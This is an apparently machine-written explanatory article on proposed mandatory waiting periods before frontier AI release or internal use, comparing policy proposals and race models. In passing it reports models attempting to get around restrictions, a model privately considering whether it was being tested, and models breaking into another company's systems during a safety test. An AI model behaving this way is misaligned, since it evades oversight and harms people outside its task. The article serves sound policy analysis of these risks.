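# Mandatory waiting periods before frontier AI releases

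## What a pre-release waiting period is and what it is meant to slow

A mandatory waiting period for frontier AI would bar a developer from releasing a new model until a fixed number of days had passed, whatever its safety tests showed. It is meant to ease competitive pressure among the handful of companies that build the most capable models. Each wants to launch before the others, and a company in a hurry can cut the time it spends testing for dangers. Supporters reason that if every company has to wait equally long, none gains by cutting its tests. As of December 2026, no law in force appears to impose such a wait. Proposals for one, voluntary arrangements that resemble one, and binding duties of other kinds do exist, and they are easy to confuse.

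A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model (one that can write, program and answer questions in many fields) at or near the highest capability yet reached. Lawmakers need a more precise definition. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable models that could have abilities sufficient to threaten public safety, but conceded that this was too loose for a regulator to use. They suggested the computing power used in training as a first way to identify such models. A US executive order of June 2026 leaves the threshold to a classified benchmarking process, according to *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a guide by the law firm Fenwick. Rules therefore differ in which companies they cover, and a "covered developer" is a company subject to the rule being discussed.

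### From training to launch

Release means making a model available to anyone outside the company that built it, whether to a few selected organisations or to the public. A good deal happens before release, as the US company Anthropic documented for one model, Claude Mythos Preview, in its *System Card* (2026), the safety document it published alongside the model.

Anthropic trained the model in two broad stages: pretraining, in which it learned from a very large body of data, and post-training, in which Anthropic shaped it into an assistant that behaves as the company wants. Developers save copies of a model during training, called snapshots, and test them. Early signs suggested a large jump in ability, so Anthropic added a 24-hour check that it had not used with earlier models. It kept the first usable version out of its agentic tools, in which a model runs commands and edits files by itself,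 while a small group checked whether the model might act against the company from inside the company's systems. The group found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and Anthropic opened the model to its staff on 24 February 2026.

That began the stage of internal use, when a developer uses a model itself before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, including to build the next model. This stage usually lasts weeks or months, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). Internal use matters a great deal to people who worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable AI models, which can then do the same. Outsiders see little of this use, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that governments cannot reliably tell which models a company runs in-house or what those models can do.

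Testing and internal use overlapped. Anthropic changed the training several times after staff ran into bad behaviour, so the finished model differed slightly from the one they had started with in February. On 7 April it went to trusted partners, which are selected organisations that receive a model before the public does. These partners maintained important software infrastructure, and Anthropic's terms restricted them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic decided against a general launch because a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems is also useful to attackers. On 9 June, a successor, Fable 5, became the first model of this class released to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

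OpenAI took a similar route with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company spent multiple weeks attacking its own safeguards, then opened a preview to trusted partners on 26 June at the US government's request. It planned a broad launch in the following weeks.

A lawmaker could require a wait before internal use, before partner access or before public launch. Anthropic's voluntary 24-hour wait is a precedent for the first, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its later model GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that must be completed before internal use. A wait before partner access keeps the model from everyone outside the company. A wait before public launch lets partners work with the model in the meantime, so with a model like Mythos Preview, defenders can start patching. Even close observers confuse these last two waits when describing the June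 order, which invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with a new model. Fenwick says the 30 days run before trusted partners receive the model, while O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, says they run before public release, a difference equal to the whole length of the partner phase.

A waiting period also needs a defined starting event. The end of training, the obvious choice, can be hard to date, since Anthropic kept adjusting Mythos Preview after staff had begun to use it. The choice of starting event can determine whether a rule has any effect. A thirty-day wait counted from 24 February would have ended on 26 March, twelve days before the partners received the model, so it would not have delayed the release. A sixty-day wait from the same date would have delayed it until 25 April.

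Some developers publish a model's trained parameters, known as open weights, so that anyone can copy and run the model. Nobody can recall a model released this way, whereas Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within days of launch when a US directive barred foreign nationals from using it.

### What testers look for, and why it takes weeks

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of test. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure what a model could do if someone misused it or if it went wrong by itself, such as breaking into computer networks, helping someone acquire a weapon, or deceiving people. Alignment evaluations test whether the model is inclined to do harm, for instance by resisting shutdown or pursuing goals nobody gave it. Developers also test their safeguards, which are the refusals and filters meant to keep a capable model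 from helping people who would misuse it. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing or arranging requests that gets past these safeguards.

A developer can quickly run automated tests on every snapshot of a model, but tests that involve people take longer. To see whether Mythos Preview could help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had experts probe it for dangerous knowledge (red-teaming) and ran uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model's help. Both took so long that Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot, then relied on automated tests to argue that the released model had comparable abilities. More computing power can shorten automated tests, but it can't speed up a trial with biologists by the same factor. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks that work across many requests used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100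 chip, which is about a month on a thousand such chips or three days on ten thousand.

The other reason is that some of the worst behaviour is rare. Anthropic's 24-hour check missed the model's worst later behaviour, which emerged only in monitored internal use. In its review, the company explained that testers need a large number of transcripts to find many of the worst behaviours, and that with only a day, the team had focused on the most blatant failures. Attempts to get around restrictions, for example, appeared in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses to staff.

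This supports the case for more time, but the extra time consisted of employees using the model on real work, where a model can also do damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, thinks release to outsiders is no longer the barrier that matters, because a capable and misaligned model would already do harm in training or in internal tests. A waiting period that begins after those stages and delays only the launch does not prevent this kind of harm.

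Outside testers work under tighter limits than developers do. Some told Axios that they now get days with a model where they used to get weeks. They often share a single usage-capped connection with other testers, and they depend on companies to grant access voluntarily. The US government has its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, but *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) judges its $15 million budget too small for systematic assessment. A longer window would ease the shortage of time, but it would do little about the usage caps or the budget unless the rule also gave testers access and money. This is presumably why Shevlane and colleagues, who suggested a minimum duration for pre-release evaluation, wanted it to cover outsiders' access as well.

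More testing time also does not make a test valid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap", in which results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in real use. One cause is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal workings and found signs that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural suite.

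Past releases set no standard for how long a waiting period should be. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4. Anthropic released a far stronger model to partners six weeks after first using it internally.

### Notice, waiting period and approval

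Governments can intervene before a release in several ways, and a hypothetical case shows how they differ. Suppose a company finishes training a model called Heron on 1 March and plans to launch it on 1 April. On 20 March an outside tester discovers that slightly rewording a forbidden request gets Heron to write working attack code against hospital networks, and the company has no fix.

Under a notice rule, the company must tell the government about Heron before release, or give officials access to it, but does not need anyone's consent. It reports the bad result and launches on 1 April. Officials know what is coming and can warn the hospitals. They may also pressure the company, which may give in to keep good relations with the government, but the rule leaves the decision with the company.

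A 60-day waiting period, counted from the end of training, would instead prevent Heron from launching before 30 April. The company may well use the extra month to repair the safeguards, since that would improve the product and the rule has already delayed the launch. It may equally spend the month on marketing, and the rule would still allow it to release Heron on 30 April without fixing the flaw.

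An approval rule forbids release until an authority agrees. If a tester finds a flaw, the authority can refuse release for as long as the flaw remains. Deployment licensing, which Anderljung and colleagues list as an option alongside reporting duties, works this way.

If Heron had passed every test, the ranking of the last two would change. An authority satisfied by mid-March could let the company launch on 1 April as planned, while the waiting period would hold even a harmless model until the end of April. A fixed wait lasts the same time whatever the test results. This makes it simple to administer, because officials need only a reliable start date and do not have to judge whether a model is safe. It also means that the wait protects the public only through what people do during it.

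In practice, a rule can combine these elements, for example by requiring notice a minimum number of days before launch. Rules can also be voluntary or binding. The US order of June 2026 is voluntary and is closest to a notice rule.

### The race, and why the wait has to be uniform

In a release race, developers bring their launches forward because rivals are about to launch. A developer's lead is how much time it is ahead of the next developer. First-mover pressure is the incentive to launch before the others, even if that means less testing.

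Launching first may bring ordinary commercial advantages. A business that has built software around one company's model must rework and retest it to switch, so early customers tend to stay. Investors want to see that the last training run produced a leading model before they fund the next, more expensive one. Researchers like to work at the company with the best model, and the press covers a record-setting model far more eagerly than one that equals it a month later. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) presented the model as a big step forward but remarked that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' breakneck pace of releases. Developers can add to the pressure themselves by firmly promising customers or investors that a model will be out by a given date, which Shevlane and colleagues advised against.

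Release also exposes the leader's model to distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* expected companies to keep their strongest models in-house partly for this reason, and to sell cheaper models they had distilled themselves.

Developers face real pressure to launch early, but other forces also influence when they release a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the pace of development "can create pressure" to put speed ahead of risk management. How often that pressure actually shortens a test is an empirical question, and people in the debate disagree about the answer.

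A uniform waiting period is the same length for every covered developer, and the argument from racing depends on that uniformity. If a company with a 20-day lead decides on its own to spend 60 days testing, and its rival launches as soon as its model is ready, the rival launches 40 days earlier. If both must wait 60 days from the same point in development, the first launches on day 60 and the second on day 80, so the first can test for the whole period and keep its 20-day lead. An approval requirement doesn't guarantee this, because an authority might take three weeks to review one model and three months to review another, which could change the order in which they reach the market.

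This calculation holds only if the rule covers both companies. If the second company is based in a country without the rule, or its model falls just below the legal threshold, it launches on day 20, and the first company is as badly off as if it had chosen to wait alone.

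## Who has proposed a waiting period, how long and before which step

The terms of a waiting period include what it covers, which event starts the clock, how many days it lasts, what the developer may not do in the meantime, who can lengthen it, and whether it is binding. Proposals published between 2023 and 2026 differ widely on these terms. Those with a definite minimum number of days, including the 60 to 90 days that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in November 2026, restrict what a developer does with a new model inside the company. Those about public launch give either no number or a maximum.

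### Proposals about public launch

The idea of a minimum testing period before release goes back at least to 2023, when Shevlane and 20 colleagues suggested that a law or an industry standard could set "a minimum duration for predeployment evaluation". The group included researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the idea already had some support inside the industry.

The suggestion takes up one sentence of a paper about how to test models, and it does not specify a number of days, a starting event or an authority that could extend the period. It does call for a minimum period for outsiders' access as well as for the evaluation as a whole. The separate minimum for access is important because, if a rule counted only the total, a developer could evaluate a model for 60 days, admit outside auditors for the last five, and comply. The access period would also start on the day the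 auditors receive the model, which is much easier to date than the end of training. Shevlane and colleagues did not rely on a minimum period alone. In their scheme, worrying results could lead to a recommendation against deployment, and a developer would widen access to a model gradually as evidence of its safety accumulated.

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-funded organisation that regulates Wall Street firms under federal oversight. At first, frontier developers would voluntarily share their models with the body for review "up to 30 days before release", the same figure as in the June 2026 executive order, number 14409. Because 30 days is an upper limit, a developer could choose to share its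 model only three days before launch.

Hassabis wants a stricter phase to follow quickly once the testing has proved reliable. A frontier model would then have to pass the body's assessment before its developer could deploy it in the United States. That is an approval rule, and he sets no limit on how long the body may take to decide. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he wanted the body operating before the end of 2026 and said that the leaders of the other major laboratories broadly agreed with the plan.

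The body would identify frontier models by their scores on benchmarks, which it would update as models improved. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. Hassabis would apply the framework to frontier models from any country, with open or closed weights. This deals with part of the coverage problem, because a foreign developer would need the same pass as an American one to enter the US market, though it could still launch everywhere else without one.

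Six weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had proposed requiring developers of the most capable models to submit them to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, before public release. CAISI would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and what risk remains, and would recommend fixes. It could not approve or block the launch. The developer would make that decision and would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

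Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would have to finish its evaluation by a deadline set in law. If it missed the deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI does not specify how many days CAISI would have or which event would start the count. The requirement would take effect only once CAISI had the expertise and capacity to carry it out. Later versions of a model would need a new evaluation only if they crossed certain thresholds, which have not been defined either.

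Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could therefore launch on the day CAISI finished or the day the deadline passed, whichever came first. If Congress set the deadline at 45 days after the handover of the model and CAISI finished on day 20, the developer could launch on day 20, even against CAISI's advice. If CAISI was still testing on day 45, the developer could launch then. The deadline limits the delay but doesn't guarantee one, as a waiting period would. When CAISI doesn't finish in time, however, the plan works like a waiting period, because the developer has waited a fixed number of days and may then launch, whatever the tests would have shown.

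In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary named after OpenAI's paper, Khan (2026) regards this deadline as the plan's critical weakness because the rule constrains releases least when CAISI has the most work. Khan, who works at the Institute for Security + Technology, would either match CAISI's funding to its workload or replace the automatic permission with an extension of limited length. The workload is a practical concern because CAISI's budget is only $15 million, according to Sexton. Khan reads the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, as implying about $100 million a year. Even with that funding, Khan expects the cost of scarce experts and classified computing facilities to make the deadline harder to meet.

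Even after a missed deadline, a developer might have some reason to let CAISI finish its evaluation. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to keep frontier systems off government computers unless the systems have undergone "a recognized safety evaluation", so a company that launched an unevaluated model could sell it to the public but perhaps not to the government. That incentive would be weaker if a private tester's evaluation also counted as recognised, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it would.

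Much of the rest of OpenAI's plan builds on California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which are the source of its requirements for published safety frameworks, audits and incident reports. The plan treats a formal role for CAISI as a step beyond these state measures. The Obernolte–Trahan draft also includes incident reporting, according to Khan. A developer might delay a release to avoid embarrassment over what it must publish or report, but these duties do not themselves impose a waiting period.

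Anthropic's plan of June 2026, published eight days after OpenAI's, included a government veto, which OpenAI's plan did not. According to Khan, the government would test models much as the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft, and could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed. Five months later, Amodei proposed a waiting period. He kept the testing and veto for public launch and applied the wait to a different step.

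### Proposals about using a model to build the next one

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines possible US legislation in five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a general slowing of the frontier. The fourth part, the speed limit, is the waiting period. Amodei rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but thinks the industry has to slow down enough to get through the current phase safely.

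Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a range. At one end, companies use AI to write data-filtering code and to speed up calculations on their chips, which they have done for years and nobody proposes to ban. At the other end is what he calls "full RSI", in which models would build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. He thinks it would be dangerous for any company to attempt this. A law against it needs a line somewhere between the two, and a list of permitted research tasks would be long and soon out of date. A waiting period draws the line by time instead, so that a company may use AI to do AI research, but not its newest AI.

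Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the terms. The waiting period would last "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a "qualified agency" would have discretion to extend it substantially. During that period, nobody could use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. Parekh (2026), who summarizes all five principles in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, writes that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

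Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction. With a 60-day wait, no model could contribute to later ones until two months after its training, however fast the research then went. Researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime, which is why Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months.

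The waiting period applies to AI research and would not delay a launch. A developer could finish a model, pass the required safety tests and sell it to the public in the third week, while its own researchers still could not use it to improve the next model. Amodei proposes a separate approval rule for launch in his other principles. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that he asks for "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organisations they license, and Parekh adds that the testers could block both releases and internal training.

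Several of the proposal's terms still need work. Gould and Bostock interpret the waiting period as starting when training ends, but that date is hard to determine, as Anthropic's repeated changes to Mythos Preview showed. "Significantly greater" needs a baseline and someone to measure against it. The agency's discretion matters most for the argument about racing between companies. Companies would keep their places in the race if the agency lengthened the wait for all covered companies at once. But if it could lengthen the wait for one troubling model and not for a rival's, the rule would work more like an approval requirement, and the agency would have the same power to change which company is ahead. The passage Häggström quotes does not make clear which of these Amodei intends.

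Amodei and OpenAI also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants the federal framework to override state laws on the same frontier risks. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says he wants federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. If that freedom extended to waiting periods, California could require 120 days even if Congress required only 60. All companies subject to California's rule would face the same wait, but the wait could differ across the country.

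### Anthropic's 14 days

In the same essay, Amodei announced a shorter, voluntary wait that Anthropic would observe by itself. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Anthropic may use the model for safety and security work from the start, as Parekh notes, and the pledge does not restrict partner access or public launch. Amodei presents the wait as an experiment, and Anthropic may lengthen it over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

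The 14-day pledge is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law. This gap is to be expected if companies are racing, since a company that waits alone falls behind. The Straits Times attributes it to pressure from investors and competitors. Häggström finds the pledge hopelessly short and objects that a company which might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

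The pledge is also easy to confuse with two other delays at Anthropic at the time. The company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the filters that detect attempts at misuse. The pause delays public launches, but it ends when the classifiers are good enough, not after a set number of days.

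The new wait is 14 times as long as the 24-hour check on Mythos Preview, but much narrower. The earlier check kept the model out of Anthropic's agentic tools altogether, while the new wait restricts only certain uses. On day three, for example, an employee could ask the model to hunt for security flaws but not to design a better training method. An engineer who uses the model to fix a fault in software that also runs the training of the next model is arguably doing both permitted and restricted work. Until Anthropic publishes more detailed definitions, its managers have to decide whether to allow such work.

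### Longer and broader waits inside the company

AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests a wait of months rather than weeks in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative ideas it developed in about a week. One of its four options would let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least a certain number of months earlier, "perhaps 9 months". This is the same kind of rule as Amodei's, but the wait is three to four and a half times as long. The group would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies could exploit them too easily. As an alternative to a waiting period, it suggests capping the measured capability of models used for AI research.

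The group lists several advantages of making researchers use older models. The rule would delay when a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its goals. The public would probably have a new model before its developer could use it for AI research, which would give society some time to respond. The rule would have its largest effect if AI research sped up very quickly, which the group considers the riskier case.

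In early November 2026, annawang, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, proposed a shorter wait with a wider ban in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026). Under the proposal, employees could not use a new model for anything except safety testing until a minimum number of days had passed. A legislative body would start with a minimum of 10 days and might go up to 90, since more capable models show problems that take longer to surface, such as those that arise when many copies work together or when a model keeps memories over a long task.

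This proposal defines the start of the waiting period more exactly than any other. The period begins when the developer files a hash of a snapshot with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the model's exact weights, so changing the weights changes the hash. The auditor can later confirm that the model in use is the one that went through the waiting period, and nobody has to decide when training ended. Training may continue throughout, and a developer that kept filing new snapshots would always be working with one at least ten days old. The proposal's author, annawang, wanted to avoid a ban on further training because it would give developers a reason to submit fewer snapshots for testing, and better methods would accumulate during the delay, allowing a larger jump afterwards.

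Under the same proposal, a family of models would count as markedly better, and come under the rule, as soon as any snapshot was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A developer could not avoid the rule by advancing in many small steps, because their total would eventually be substantial. In an emergency, if a harmful model were already doing damage and the developer had just trained one that could counter it, the auditor could release that one snapshot early for that purpose only. A public body would then confirm or revoke the decision.

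The ban is broad enough to address Hobbhahn's worry about harm before release, but allowing only safety testing would also delay discoveries like those made with Mythos Preview, whose worst behaviour was exposed by monitored internal use. The rule could avoid much of this delay if it counted monitored trials on ordinary tasks as safety tests.

The proposals would have produced very different dates for Mythos Preview. Suppose each waiting period had started on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic opened the model to its staff. Under annawang's opening figure, ordinary internal use would have begun on 6 March. Anthropic's researchers could have used the model to improve later ones from 10 March under the company's pledge, from 25 April at the earliest or 25 May at the latest under Amodei's proposal (without any extension), and from 24 November under a nine-month rule. None of these rules delays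 release, so the trusted partners could still have received the model on 7 April, as they did. Under a 60-day wait, they would have had it for 18 days before Anthropic could use it to improve later models.

| Proposal | Who is covered | Clock starts | Length | Off limits meanwhile | Who may extend | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues | Developers of frontier models | Not specified | A minimum, with no number | Deployment | Not specified | Suggestion for industry standards or regulation |
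| Executive Order 14409 | Developers of models above a classified threshold | Government access to the model | Up to 30 days | Partner access or public launch; accounts differ | Not specified | Voluntary |
| OpenAI | Developers of the most capable models | Left to legislation | Until CAISI finishes or its deadline passes; no number | Public launch | Nobody; a missed deadline frees the developer | Proposed law |
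| Hassabis, opening phase | Developers of models above benchmark thresholds | Handover to the standards body | Up to 30 days | Nothing | Not specified | Proposed voluntary scheme |
| Hassabis, later phase | The same developers | No fixed clock | Until the model passes | Deployment in the United States | The standards body, by withholding a pass | Proposed requirement |
| Amodei | Companies at or near the frontier | End of training, as Gould and Bostock read it | 60 to 90 days at first | Using the model to improve later frontier models | A qualified agency | Proposed law |
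| Anthropic's pledge | Anthropic | End of training | 14 days | Research to make later models more capable | Anthropic | Voluntary experiment |
| AI Futures Project | US frontier companies | End of training | Perhaps 9 months | Using the model in AI research | Not specified | Tentative proposal for regulation |
| annawang | Developers of substantially more capable models | Filing of a hash with an auditor | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | All internal use except safety testing | A legislative body | Proposed law |

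## The case for an equal delay

A company can't control how long its rivals test their models, so one that wants to test thoroughly may stop early to avoid falling behind. If every company must wait six weeks before a release, one that skips its tests reaches the market no sooner than one that runs them during the wait.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the heads of the largest AI laboratories said publicly that capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. It also mentions stock exchanges, which halt trading at a level fixed in advance so that nobody has to make the decision in a panic. A fixed wait would do something similar inside an AI company, because employees who want three more weeks of tests would no longer have to persuade the company to postpone the launch.

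### What a wait does to a five-day lead

Suppose developer A finishes training L days before rival B, B will test for only s days, and the law requires a wait of D days after training ends. Without the law, B would launch on day L + s, counting from the day A finishes training, so A could test for just under L + s days and still launch first. With the law, B launches on day L + max(s, D), where max(s, D) is the larger of s and D, so A can test for just under L + max(s, D) days.

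Take a lead of 5 days, a rival that tests for 10, and a full test that needs 45.

| Rule | Testing A can afford and still launch first | B launches | A launches after a full test | A's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | Under 15 days | Day 15 | Day 45 | 30 days behind |
| 30-day wait | Under 35 days | Day 35 | Day 45 | 10 days behind |
| 45-day wait | Under 50 days | Day 50 | Day 45 | 5 days ahead |

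Without a law, A loses a day of its lead for every day it tests. Under a mandatory wait of D days, A loses a day of lead only for each day it tests beyond the first D. A 30-day wait more than doubles the testing A can do without losing its lead, but A would still fall behind if it ran the full test. Any wait longer than 40 days would let A finish the test and stay ahead, because its five-day lead covers the remaining days.

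The table assumes that B's plans are fixed. If B can respond, A's position without a law is worse. Suppose A tests for 14 days. B can cut its own tests to 8 days and launch on day 13, so A has to cut to 12, and B can cut again. If both care only about being first, this ends with B not testing at all and A testing for just under 5 days. A 45-day wait prevents this undercutting, and A can test for just under 50 days and still launch first, even if B does no testing.

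An equal delay doesn't change the order of launches or the time between them. If developer A finishes its model on day 0 and developer B on day 5, they launch on days 10 and 15 after 10 days of testing each, or on days 45 and 50 after a 45-day wait. So a developer that would never wait alone might accept a law that makes everyone wait. B can no longer overtake A by testing less, but the developer behind B can't overtake B that way either.

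The delay doesn't accumulate from one model to the next. A company that finishes a new model every 120 days would still release one every 120 days, but each release would come later than it could have. An equal delay preserves a company's lead over a rival only when both companies' models have to wait. If company B already sells the best model on the market when company A finishes a better one, the wait gives B extra weeks with the best model on sale.

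An equal delay may also preserve the value of a lead. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models competition between laboratories with a formula in which only the difference between arrival dates affects the odds of winning, so moving every date by a month changes nobody's odds. Under a formula based on the ratio of the dates, an equal delay would hurt the leader, since day 15 is 50% later than day 10 but day 50 is only 11% later than day 45. For product launches the difference seems the better measure, because a company that launches five days before its competitor gets five days of sales alone on the market, however long both waited beforehand.

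### Why rivals undercut each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of undercutting as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the winner's precautions; otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it doesn't care who builds a safe AI, to 1, where a rival building safe AI is as bad for it as the disaster.

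When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's precautions (p) equal its lead (d) divided by the enmity (e), up to a maximum of 1. To win, the second team would have to cut its precautions to slightly below p − d, which would also be its chance of a safe success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is p(1 − e). The two are equal when p = d/e, so the second team then gains nothing by undercutting. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader takes precautions of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

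Armstrong and colleagues did not include a legal minimum, but one is easy to add. Suppose no team may set its precautions below 0.5. With the same lead and enmity, the leader can now raise its precautions to just under 0.7 and still win, and the chance of disaster falls to about 30%. The 0.7 is the lead plus the minimum, just as the longest A can test and still release first is L + D when D is larger than s. The comparison overstates the benefit of a waiting period, though, because precautions in this model are safety by definition and cannot be wasted, while a company can easily waste the days it is required to wait.

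*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) described the race as a collective action problem, in which all companies would be better off if everyone cooperated but each expects to gain by not cooperating. If they all cut their safety work, they end up in roughly the same competitive positions with riskier products. All three authors gave OpenAI as their affiliation, and OpenAI wrote on its website that many companies believe they can't insist on safe releases because others might beat them to market.

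Whether a company cooperates depends on its trust in the others and on the payoffs. Suppose two companies each choose whether to test thoroughly. If both test, each gets 3, and if both skip, each gets 1. If only one tests, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each company does better by skipping, whether the other tests (4 rather than 3) or skips (1 rather than 0), yet both would be better off if both tested. Companies can escape this trap if they deal with each other repeatedly and can punish cheating, or if something changes the payoffs. A uniform wait changes them by making an early launch impossible, so a company that skips tests alone no longer benefits from launching first, and one that tests alone no longer loses out by being slower. Even with a waiting period, the company that skips still saves the cost of the tests.

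Askell and colleagues also considered why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces have already raised the minimum level of safety. This supports a common minimum standard, but not specifically a fixed wait, since drug regulators require approval rather than a set delay.

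Experiments with people give the undercutting story some support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and participants' choices also depended on their opponent's previous moves. If companies behave the same way, B is more likely than A to cut its tests first, and A is likely to follow. Unlike the participants, companies have customers, lawyers and employees, so the experiment is better evidence about the motive than about how often companies act on it.

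### Why fear of disaster may not be enough

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that, without a law, even a large danger won't make companies careful if the disaster would hit everyone equally. The model has two identical players, each deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any human cognitive task. The first to deploy pays a cost I and wins a prize V, and in the simplest case the other gets nothing. Deployment is safe with probability π; otherwise, both players suffer a catastrophe of size C.

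The leader's expected payoff is then πV − (1 − π)C − I, and the follower's is −(1 − π)C. The difference is πV − I, which does not include C, so making the catastrophe larger gives neither player a reason to let the other go first.

If, for illustration, the prize is 100, the cost 10, the catastrophe 1,000 and the chance of safety 80%, the leader can expect to lose 130 and the follower 200. Deploying has a large expected loss, but it is still better than letting the rival deploy. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this holds the "suicide region". With these numbers it runs from 12.5 to 262.5, and a larger catastrophe widens it.

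The result depends on each player being certain that the other will deploy anyway. If one player's restraint led the other to hold back too, neither would deploy and there would be no loss. Tan accepts that cooperation may be possible before a race starts, citing a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail once the race is under way because they don't change the payoffs.

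A binding wait also leaves the payoffs unchanged, but it prevents the players from deploying on the early dates they would otherwise choose. In Tan's model, the chance of safety rises with time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly (π = 1 − e^(−λt)). With an invented rate of λ = 0.05 a day, ten days of research would give a 39% chance of safety and 45 days an 89% chance. The formula assumes that all time spent waiting is spent learning.

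The wait could also weaken a reason for racing that affects safety-minded companies. A developer that believes it is more careful than its rival has an extra motive to deploy first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. It equals the loss from a catastrophe (C) multiplied by the difference between the two developers' chances of safety. If A puts its own chance at 80% and B's at 70%, a loss of 1,000 adds 100 to A's reasons for going first. A law that makes B test for longer narrows the gap and gives A less reason to hurry.

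Tan prefers remedies that change the payoff from winning. One would require a developer to post capital that it forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. Tan concedes that nobody could post enough to fully correct the incentive, because the collateral would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe. Another would require the winner to share the prize, and an equal split would remove the reward for being first. A waiting period is much easier to impose than either remedy, but it leaves that reward in place, so companies will still compete for it wherever the law allows.

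### A developer that would delay anyway

A developer may sometimes want to delay a public launch for its own reasons. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a laboratory whose new AI system is useful for both attacking and defending software. The laboratory can release it to everyone at once, withhold it from everyone, or give it to defenders first and to everyone else after a chosen number of weeks.

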